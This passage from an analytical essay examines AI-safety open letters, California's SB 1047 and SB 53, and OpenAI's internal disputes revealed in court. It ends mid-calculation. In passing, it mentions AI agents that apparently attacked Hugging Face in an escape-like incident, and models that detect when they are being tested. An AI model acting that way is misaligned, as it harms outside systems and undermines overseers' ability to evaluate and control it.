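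The institute responded to the concern about competition by saying that six months is too short for another country to catch up. This is probably true of a single pause, but it is less reassuring if governments keep extending it. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell said that many people had misunderstood the letter as a proposal to ban AI research.

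LeCun's remarks partly support Russell. LeCun opposed any limit on research and development but was willing to regulate products, and he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development. By that classification, the pause would have largely affected products. He could still answer that governments should intervene when a company offers a product to the public, not while it is training one.

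Ng's confidence that AI would not escape for decades looks less justified since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He was talking about a system clever enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, which those agents were not. But when he contrasted AI with viruses, he assumed that people would notice an escape and find the right servers in time.

When an audience member asked why Bengio had signed, LeCun, who then worked for Meta, cited politics rather than science. He said his old friend saw danger in companies controlling a technology for profit, which LeCun did not think was bad in itself. If LeCun was right about Bengio's motives, part of their disagreement was about corporate power, which experiments on neural networks could not have settled.

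### Twenty-two words on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in a preamble that they wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it.

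This time Hinton signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later wrote about bridging AI safety and AI ethics. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading players had not signed the pause letter. Meta's leaders had not signed the new statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false signatures.

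Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said it was a common misconception, even within the field, that only a handful of people had such fears. A list of signatories is good evidence against that misconception, regardless of how many people declined to sign.

A critic writing in Undark asked what action to reduce the risk of extinction "would even look like", and suggested that AI companies would benefit if the public worried about distant threats instead of surveillance and lost jobs. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that he had great respect for some of the signatories but didn't understand how AI could cause extinction, and that he wanted to discuss more realistic risks.

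Gebru, one of the AI industry's best-known critics, signed a different statement in 2023 alongside former White House advisers and Google DeepMind researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, one of the former advisers, said when she shared it that both present harms and uncertain future ones deserved urgent attention.

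The critic in Undark was right that the extinction statement proposes no measures. At least one lawmaker, US Representative Ted Lieu, signed it, but he endorsed only a priority. A company or government that wanted to act on the statement would first have to decide what to do, and the signatories had not agreed on that.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's page now lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter has. The publication date comes from Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

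The signatories were also more varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the Pope. The institute's list of notable supporters doesn't include the head of any frontier AI company.

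The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second result to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of that 95% may have had no opinion or wanted a regulated race. The 64% figure is a better estimate of support for the statement, although the poll came from an organisation with a strong view.

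Signatories disagreed about what the letter asked for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the letter doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, what developers could still do, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

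LeCun's doubts could help to stop a legislature from passing a prohibition like this, which is the usual effect of public disagreement. Once the prohibition was in force, though, the condition about consensus would mean that disagreement kept it in place, since LeCun could not get it lifted while Hinton and Bengio still objected.

### Wide support and strong demands

The pause letter and the extinction statement suggest a simple rule, that a shorter text wins wider support but demands less. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each separate claim in a letter is acceptable to 80% of experts, independently of the others, and that people sign only if they accept everything. Then the share willing to sign is

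0.8^(number of claims)

which is 80% for one claim, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Real signatories are more forgiving, as Vardi was, so support falls less steeply than this. But some will still refuse over a single sentence. One pause-letter signatory made the same point on a forum for effective altruists, in a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, saying that an extremely simple statement makes it easier to get a broad coalition on board.

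The superintelligence statement doesn't fit the rule, because it was short, widely supported and strict.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public agree |
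| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed | None among the notable signatories |
| Furthest stage of adoption | Discussed | Endorsed, but only as a priority | Endorsed |

Whether people sign a letter seems to depend less on its length than on what they would have to give up. Prince Harry would give up nothing if governments prohibited superintelligence, while a company trying to build it would lose its main project. All three chief executives signed the one text that let them carry on as before. A strict demand can therefore attract a very large number of signatories but not the few who could put it into effect without a law.

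The stricter letters may still have been worthwhile. If the companies will not agree, campaigners need a legislature, and a coalition that runs from Bannon to Rice may be more useful there than three chief executives. Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence came eleven months after the statement, but also two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill proposed a permanent ban, whereas the statement had set conditions for lifting one. Showing that the statement influenced the bill would require drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the bill.

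### Where the words went

In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the full 22-word sentence on extinction to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She credited it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, then set out what Europe should do about AI.

In her September 2023 State of the Union speech, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She urged the Parliament and member states to finish the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so the statement can't have caused the proposal, though it might have affected later amendments. She also called for an international panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate science, which fits the signatories' concern. Her only new announcement about AI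 was that start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's supercomputers, which would tend to speed up AI development. She could quote the warning and offer the computers in the same speech because the signatories hadn't asked for anything that ruled this out.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat her quotation as a sign that stories of AI catastrophe are already shaping policy. They also cite Bengio's appointment in 2024 as chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Center for AI Safety's help in drafting California's SB 1047. Their study reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk and was not designed to test what caused any of these decisions. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, although he has publicly mocked the idea. Bengio's appointment is their best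 European example, because a chair can influence the wording of rules, while a quotation in a speech may have no effect on them.

The pause letter got similar attention. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO had used it to press governments to act faster on the agency's existing principles for ethical AI. In the same week, a campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT, a request the group had probably begun preparing before the letter appeared. Both organizations may have benefited from the publicity, but neither adopted the pause. At the end of May, Popular Science noted that nobody had put it into effect.

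Some of the letter's lesser-known recommendations had better prospects, since a government could require watermarks or audits without stopping anyone's training run. Gebru and her co-authors pointed out that they had already proposed some of the same measures in 2021, including ways to tell synthetic media from real. A legislator who later voted for a watermarking rule could have got the idea from the letter, from its critics or from somewhere else.

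## The California bills SB 1047 and SB 53

Unlike an open letter, a California law can bind most of the companies that build frontier models, because they have their headquarters or many customers in the state. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required those companies to guard against disasters. Bustamante reports that the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. After heavy amendment in August, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it again by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year later. The drafts, letters and votes survive, so readers can check who made which changes.

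### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. An analysis of an earlier version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A developer had to:

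- protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a written safety plan before training began
- test before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone else to cause one
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

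Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check what their biggest customers were doing, and employees who reported dangers got legal protection.

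The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation did harm or created an imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine could be at most $10 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. The attorney general could also seek damages, which were probably the bigger threat.

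### Who took which side

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. In August 2024 they and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom that it was the bare minimum for effective regulation. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton wanted a law with "real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start.

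Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks, argued against the bill in Fortune that August. She thought it would hurt universities, small companies and people who share their models openly, and would do nothing about bias or faked images. Ng and LeCun also opposed it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The bill exempted smaller developers, so opposition from three of the largest is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of regulatory capture.

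### Liability

SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. Wiener argued that start-ups would face no new liability, because people could already sue a careless developer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, replied that contracts between software makers and their users usually block such claims. The firm was probably right that the bill added liability, because it gave the attorney general new grounds to sue.

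More liability isn't necessarily a fault, though. Li objected that developers can't foresee every use of their models, but the bill didn't require them to, because it covered only a short list of disasters. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies. None of these factors would have been decisive, so a careful developer still couldn't have been certain of winning.

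Ng's more basic objection was that governments should regulate the products built with AI models rather than the models themselves. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. In a letter that July, Anthropic (2024) gave a reason to treat AI differently. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer should share the blame if it had taken too little care.

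### Open models

Anthropic's argument is weakest for open models, whose internal settings anyone can download. A user can remove the refusals with some extra training (fine-tuning), and the developer can't recall the copies. An open model is therefore more like the laptop. This was the opponents' strongest argument, because the bill would have made developers answer for changes they couldn't control.

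The shutdown requirement in SB 1047's final text covered only copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes a copy on somebody else's computer. This removes the basis for one version of this argument, Li's fear that programmers would stop building on open models if the original developer had to be able to switch them off.

The rest of the argument still holds, because the bill required developers to consider what others might turn a model into before releasing it, and to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't cause a critical harm. This duty didn't cover harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Publishing a fairly harmless model would have stayed legal, but publishing one that could really help someone make a biological weapon might not have.

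Bengio expected such models, so he saw that as the purpose of the law. LeCun thought the danger imaginary, so he saw only drawbacks, including that cautious lawyers might advise against publishing models that were far from dangerous. Better drafting could have made it clearer which models counted as dangerous, but it couldn't have settled the disagreement over whether such models were coming.

### Thresholds

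Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill's limits would soon catch start-ups. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, where there had been none 16 months earlier, and cited growth in training computation of 4.1 times a year. At that rate the largest models would go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in

log(10/3) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. The firm compared the limit to export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers" that were weaker than a modern phone.

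The phone comparison works against a limit on computation alone, but SB 1047 also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size drops below that threshold and the law no longer covers it. The firm said that early start-ups routinely spend more than this on training, but its evidence was how much they had raised from investors, not what they had spent on a single model.

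The firm's claim about fine-tuning was better supported. At the time it wrote, the bill could cover a company that fine-tuned a large model with enough computation, regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost.

### Titles and motives

Both sides also used boundary-work, and their experts had such similar titles that legislators could not have chosen between them on titles alone. Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the "Godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Newsom called Li the "godmother of AI" when he announced the veto. Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li as California's leading AI academic and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

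Andreessen Horowitz claimed "keen insight" into AI because it had invested in many AI companies, and it objected to Wiener's description of its staff as fearmongers. LeCun, who then worked for Meta, blamed the bill on deluded think tanks. Anthropic complained that the officials who would set the standards "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models". The complaint was true and relevant, but requiring that experience would also disqualify most of the professors on both sides and leave the companies to write their own rules.

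Critics also accused individual experts of having money at stake. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells safety testing. Opponents pointed out that the bill would create demand for auditors. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

Li had helped found World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and supporters of the bill thought this made her an interested party too. She did not give up the company. The best reply in her defense is that she had campaigned for public computing power for universities since 2020, well before World Labs existed, so she can't have invented her concern for academic research to please the company's investors.

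A financial interest matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can read the shutdown clause and see whether Li was right about it, whoever funds her company, but an investor's claims about start-ups' private accounts are much harder to check.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August in response to stakeholders including Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Comparing the two opponents' letters with the final text shows which of their objections he met.

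| Objection | Raised by | Final text of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Company officers could commit perjury by misjudging risks | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Perjury penalty removed |
| A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, had vague and wide powers | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Division abolished, but an existing agency and a new nine-member board got some of its powers |
| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Anthropic | "Reasonable care" |
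| No minimum cost for fine-tuned models | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | $10 million minimum |
| Large fines before anyone is hurt | Anthropic | Only for harm or imminent danger, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Cloud companies had to check their customers | Anthropic | Kept |
| 72 hours is too short for reporting incidents | Anthropic | Kept |
| Contractors had whistleblower rights | Anthropic | Kept |

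The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the version of the bill for the April hearing already included a plan for a state body to oversee developers. Wiener gave up the original form of that plan within weeks of Anthropic's letter.

Anthropic had asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the bill adopted the first figure. This match is good evidence that the company influenced the text. The new minimum also met some of Li's concern for people who adapt open models, but she published her article on 6 August, two weeks after Anthropic had named the figure. The number therefore can't have come from her article, though the article may have made Wiener more willing to agree to it.

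On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that SB 1047 was now about halfway between the original and the version his company wanted. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Newspapers often counted this as support, although it gave the governor little reason to sign.

Other opponents did not drop their objections. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still found "substantial problems" with how the bill worked. Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto, calling the rules premature and stressing AI's importance to economic growth. In the state Senate, votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though the bill had become weaker.

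### The veto

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

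Newsom's veto message names no scientist. It also leaves out liability and open models, although Newsom had told a conference in San Francisco on 17 September that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Near the top, it cites the fact that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which had nothing to do with how the bill worked.

Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He relied on their credibility and gave no evidence. His more telling complaint was that he would have welcomed the governor's objections while there was still time to change the bill, which implies that Newsom's office had not raised them. Governors often keep quiet about bills until the bills reach them, so the silence doesn't prove that the objections were an afterthought.

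Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was effectively final because an override needed 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, six more than the bill had won. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom for protecting innovation.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leaders in the field would help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, helped lead this work and so advised on what should replace the bill. She led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

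### What the governor's experts recommended

The group's report went beyond Li's objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took its account of the risks largely from the international report that Bengio chairs. Bengio and Lessig, who had both urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, were among the draft's reviewers.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group interpreted that broadly to include simulations, tests and the history of other industries. It argued that officials needn't wait for harm to happen, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. On this point the group was closer to Wiener than to the veto message.

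They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Some models could detect when researchers were testing them. Developers disclosed little. On a transparency index, the major companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

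The group recommended "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish their safety practices and outsiders should be able to check them. It took no position on any bill.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener used the report in drafting SB 53. The table below compares the group's advice with the bill as amended in September 2025, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

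| Subject | Expert report | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Kept |
| Tests before release | Publish results and say how independent the testers were | Large developers must publish summaries with each new model | Kept |
| Models used only inside the company | Oversight is critical | Regular confidential summaries to the state's emergency office | Kept |
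| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | The same, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Protects employees who work on the gravest risks, but not contractors | Partly kept |
| Outside assessment | Essential | Developers must say how far they used it, but need not use it | Mostly dropped |
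| Legal protection for independent testers | Recommended | None | Dropped |
| Sources of training data, and how people use models | Disclose more | Not covered | Dropped |
| Which developers are covered | Avoid general measures of company size, and don't use computation alone | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Advice not followed |
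| Fines | No amount proposed | Up to $1 million per violation | Added |
| Public computing cluster | Outside its scope | A plan for one, called CalCompute | Added, from SB 1047 |

SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing dangerous models, shutdown requirement, checks on cloud customers and board for frontier models.

Wiener and his allies made some of the largest cuts shortly before the final vote. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue limit at $100 million and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The committee's analysis attributes the later changes to "opposition concerns". The experts had called outside assessment essential, so their advice is unlikely to explain the removal of the audits.

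SB 53 also gave Anthropic several things it had failed to get in 2024. Developers had 15 days to report incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for. Contractors lost their protection, and each developer decided what its safety framework contained. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments (Anthropic, 2025).

But the company didn't get what it had called the core of its proposal, that a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe should share liability for it. In August 2024 it had warned that disclosure alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure, because a company can be fined for breaking its own plan. For a company at the revenue limit, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

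Anthropic cited the expert report's phrase "trust but verify" in support of SB 53. Three business groups quoted the report's warning against limits based on company size, and asked for the bill to cover risky models from small developers too. The legislature kept the size limit, even though the experts and the lobbyists agreed on this point. Quotations from the report are therefore poor evidence that the experts' advice determined what a clause says.

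The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0, before Wiener added the main rules on safety frameworks. Opposition grew about as much as it had over SB 1047, but without a similar public fight among famous scientists. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 had become stricter between the votes, while SB 1047 had become weaker.

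Publishing a safety framework, which several companies had already done voluntarily, moved from "promised" to "binding" in the five stages of adoption. The legislature approved compulsory audits in 2024, but they never became law.

### Did the scientists change the governor's mind?

Newsom certainly knew that experts opposed SB 1047. He announced Li's role on the day of the veto, so his office must have been in touch with her beforehand. But he might already have decided to veto the bill and wanted a respected scientist's support.

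Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is more informative. Like SB 1047, it applies only to models that take a huge amount of computation to train, and it ignores whether anyone uses them in high-risk settings. He had objected to both features in his veto message. Suppose there was a 15% chance that he would sign such a law if those objections had decided the veto, and a 60% chance if they hadn't. His signature then cuts the odds that they were decisive to a quarter of what they were. These percentages are invented, and Newsom could reply that narrow coverage does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure. Even so, his stated objections probably don't fully explain the veto.

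The two bills differed most in liability, audits and the size of the fines. Companies had objected to all three in SB 1047. Li had also objected to the liability, so it isn't possible to tell from Newsom's signing of SB 53 whether he had listened to her or to the companies.

The economic and political explanation has more direct support. Newsom opened his veto message with California's lead in AI, and business groups had asked for a veto on similar grounds. When he signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Newsom wanted to lead on AI safety without driving AI companies away, he had good reason to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53, regardless of Li's views.

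New York offers a rough comparison. Its legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed to cut that maximum to $1 million. New York therefore reduced its penalties as California had, but with much less public quarreling between famous scientists. New York's negotiators could copy California's law, however, so this isn't an independent test.

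Economic and political reasons probably mattered more to Newsom than any scientific argument, but the split among scientists likely made his veto of SB 1047 easier to defend, which may have contributed to his decision. If Li, Ng and LeCun had joined Hinton and Bengio in supporting the bill, Newsom would have had to go against most of the field's best-known scientists, and he might have signed it or asked for changes earlier.

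The governor's file on the bill, which would normally include recommendations from his staff and state agencies, could show which account is right. A memo from early September advising him to sign, followed by a meeting with Li and a new memo repeating her arguments, would be strong evidence that she changed the outcome. A draft of the veto message from before her article appeared on 6 August would nearly rule that out. If Li was first invited to advise the state before the staff had finished assessing the bill, that would suggest they wanted an expert to help justify a veto.

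Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California law lets a departing governor keep many papers from the public for decades, but not the files on bills the legislature sent him. Researchers may soon be able to read his staff's advice on both bills, but not anything that donors, executives and scientists told him by phone.

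## Disputes inside OpenAI in testimony and company records

Company leaders can usually keep their arguments private, but many of those at OpenAI became public after Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, sued. The case made public hundreds of exhibits, including emails, texts and diary entries, and executives had to testify under oath. This evidence can be compared with what happened to two safety arrangements: a board that could dismiss the chief executive, and teams that assessed how dangerous new models were.

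People who wanted to win an argument chose most of these records, so a message that embarrassed both sides might be missing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, draws on the court case and on posts that OpenAI published in March and December 2024. The witnesses also had their own interests. Musk has a rival company, xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, revealed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

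### Musk and the question of control

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December they launched OpenAI as a nonprofit with the researcher Ilya Sutskever, Brockman and others.

The need for money soon forced OpenAI's founders to decide who was in charge. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Sutskever guessed that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that, by the company's account, OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. Even a tenth of Sutskever's figure would be about seven times that total. A for-profit company could raise far more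 by selling shares, but then the founders had to agree on who would own it.

The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever objected on 20 September 2017 in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and Brockman and Sutskever thought it a bad idea to set up a company that would let Musk create one instead.

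They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He left the board in 2018, after what OpenAI describes as a failed attempt to make it part of Tesla, his car company.

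The founders agreed that AGI would be dangerous in the wrong hands but disagreed about who should control it. That was their main argument about safety, which makes safety hard to separate from control in this quarrel. Nobody in the exchange proposed a test, a pause or any limit on research.

Musk was willing to consider a for-profit company while he expected to run it, but once the others resisted, he told them to remain a nonprofit or leave. That suggests he cared more about control than about legal form. He could reply that he trusted himself with the technology more than he trusted them, which is a view about safety, though one that served his interests. Brockman and Sutskever also stood to gain, since they would have more power in a company that Musk didn't run.

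In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's board. Musk's departure made the need for other investors more urgent, but the company would probably have sought them anyway because of the cost of computing.

### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left in December 2020. The next year he and six other former leaders of the company founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

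No court has examined why the founders left, so the evidence is mostly what they have chosen to say. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell products. He said they had their own vision of how to develop AI carefully, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. The disagreement was about safety, but also about control, because Amodei couldn't make OpenAI follow his approach.

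People who lose an argument over safety at one company can start another and adopt their own rules there, which is faster than persuading a legislature. But when the seven left, OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to press for caution and gained a competitor that gave it a reason to hurry. Nobody can say whether their departure made AI development safer overall without knowing what they would have achieved by staying.

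### November 2023

The board that oversaw OpenAI's for-profit arm had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefited humanity. It could dismiss the chief executive even if investors wanted to keep him. As a safety measure, this power was binding, but nobody had yet tried to use it.

The board then had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). In October 2023 Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can show that their promises are sincere. It praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot, and contrasted this with the rush that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman complained to her that the paper hurt OpenAI. Toner later said he then lied to other directors to get her removed from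 the board. A person close to Altman told The New Yorker he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. Under oath in October 2025, he confirmed that in it he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also said that most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had since learned to rely less on secondhand accounts.

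On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned, and Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three senior researchers followed that night. One of them, Aleksander Mądry, led the team that evaluated potential risks from AI. His resignation does not fit easily with accounts of the crisis as a fight between people who cared about safety and people who cared about money.

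More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever regretted his part in removing Altman. The employees may have admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have been canceled if the company collapsed. Altman returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo kept his.

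Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, described the directors who left as the ones focused on AGI safety, according to Fortune (2024). But in its March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI did not publish the full text.

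A breakdown in trust could still be a safety problem, because outside directors depend on managers for information. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. If she was right, the directors couldn't tell whether those procedures worked, even if no particular model alarmed them.

### Murati's testimony about a safety review

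OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before their release. In a video deposition presented at the 2026 trial, Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass this review. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Murati also said that by autumn 2023 she found Altman "not always" candid, that he had undermined her, and that he had pitted executives against one another.

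Lying under oath is a crime, which is a reason to take her answers seriously, but she also runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Her testimony is evidence of a false statement about a safety review, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without a review or that it was dangerous. A message in which the lawyers described their advice would be stronger evidence than her belief.

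Her testimony also provides limited independent support for Sutskever's memorandum. The two make similar accusations, but much of his material came from her. Toner and McCauley told the jury about the board's concerns too. They had seen some things themselves, but they had also read the memorandum before they voted.

### What happened to the board's power

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody proved that they had misused it. The dismissal failed because the employees wouldn't accept it. A board's power over a chief executive therefore depends partly on whether the staff will stay.

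This can be put as a simple calculation. Let *a* be how well the mission does if the chief executive stays, *b* how well it does if he goes and the staff remain, and *c* how well it does if he goes and they leave too. If *q* is the chance that the staff remain, dismissing him is worthwhile when

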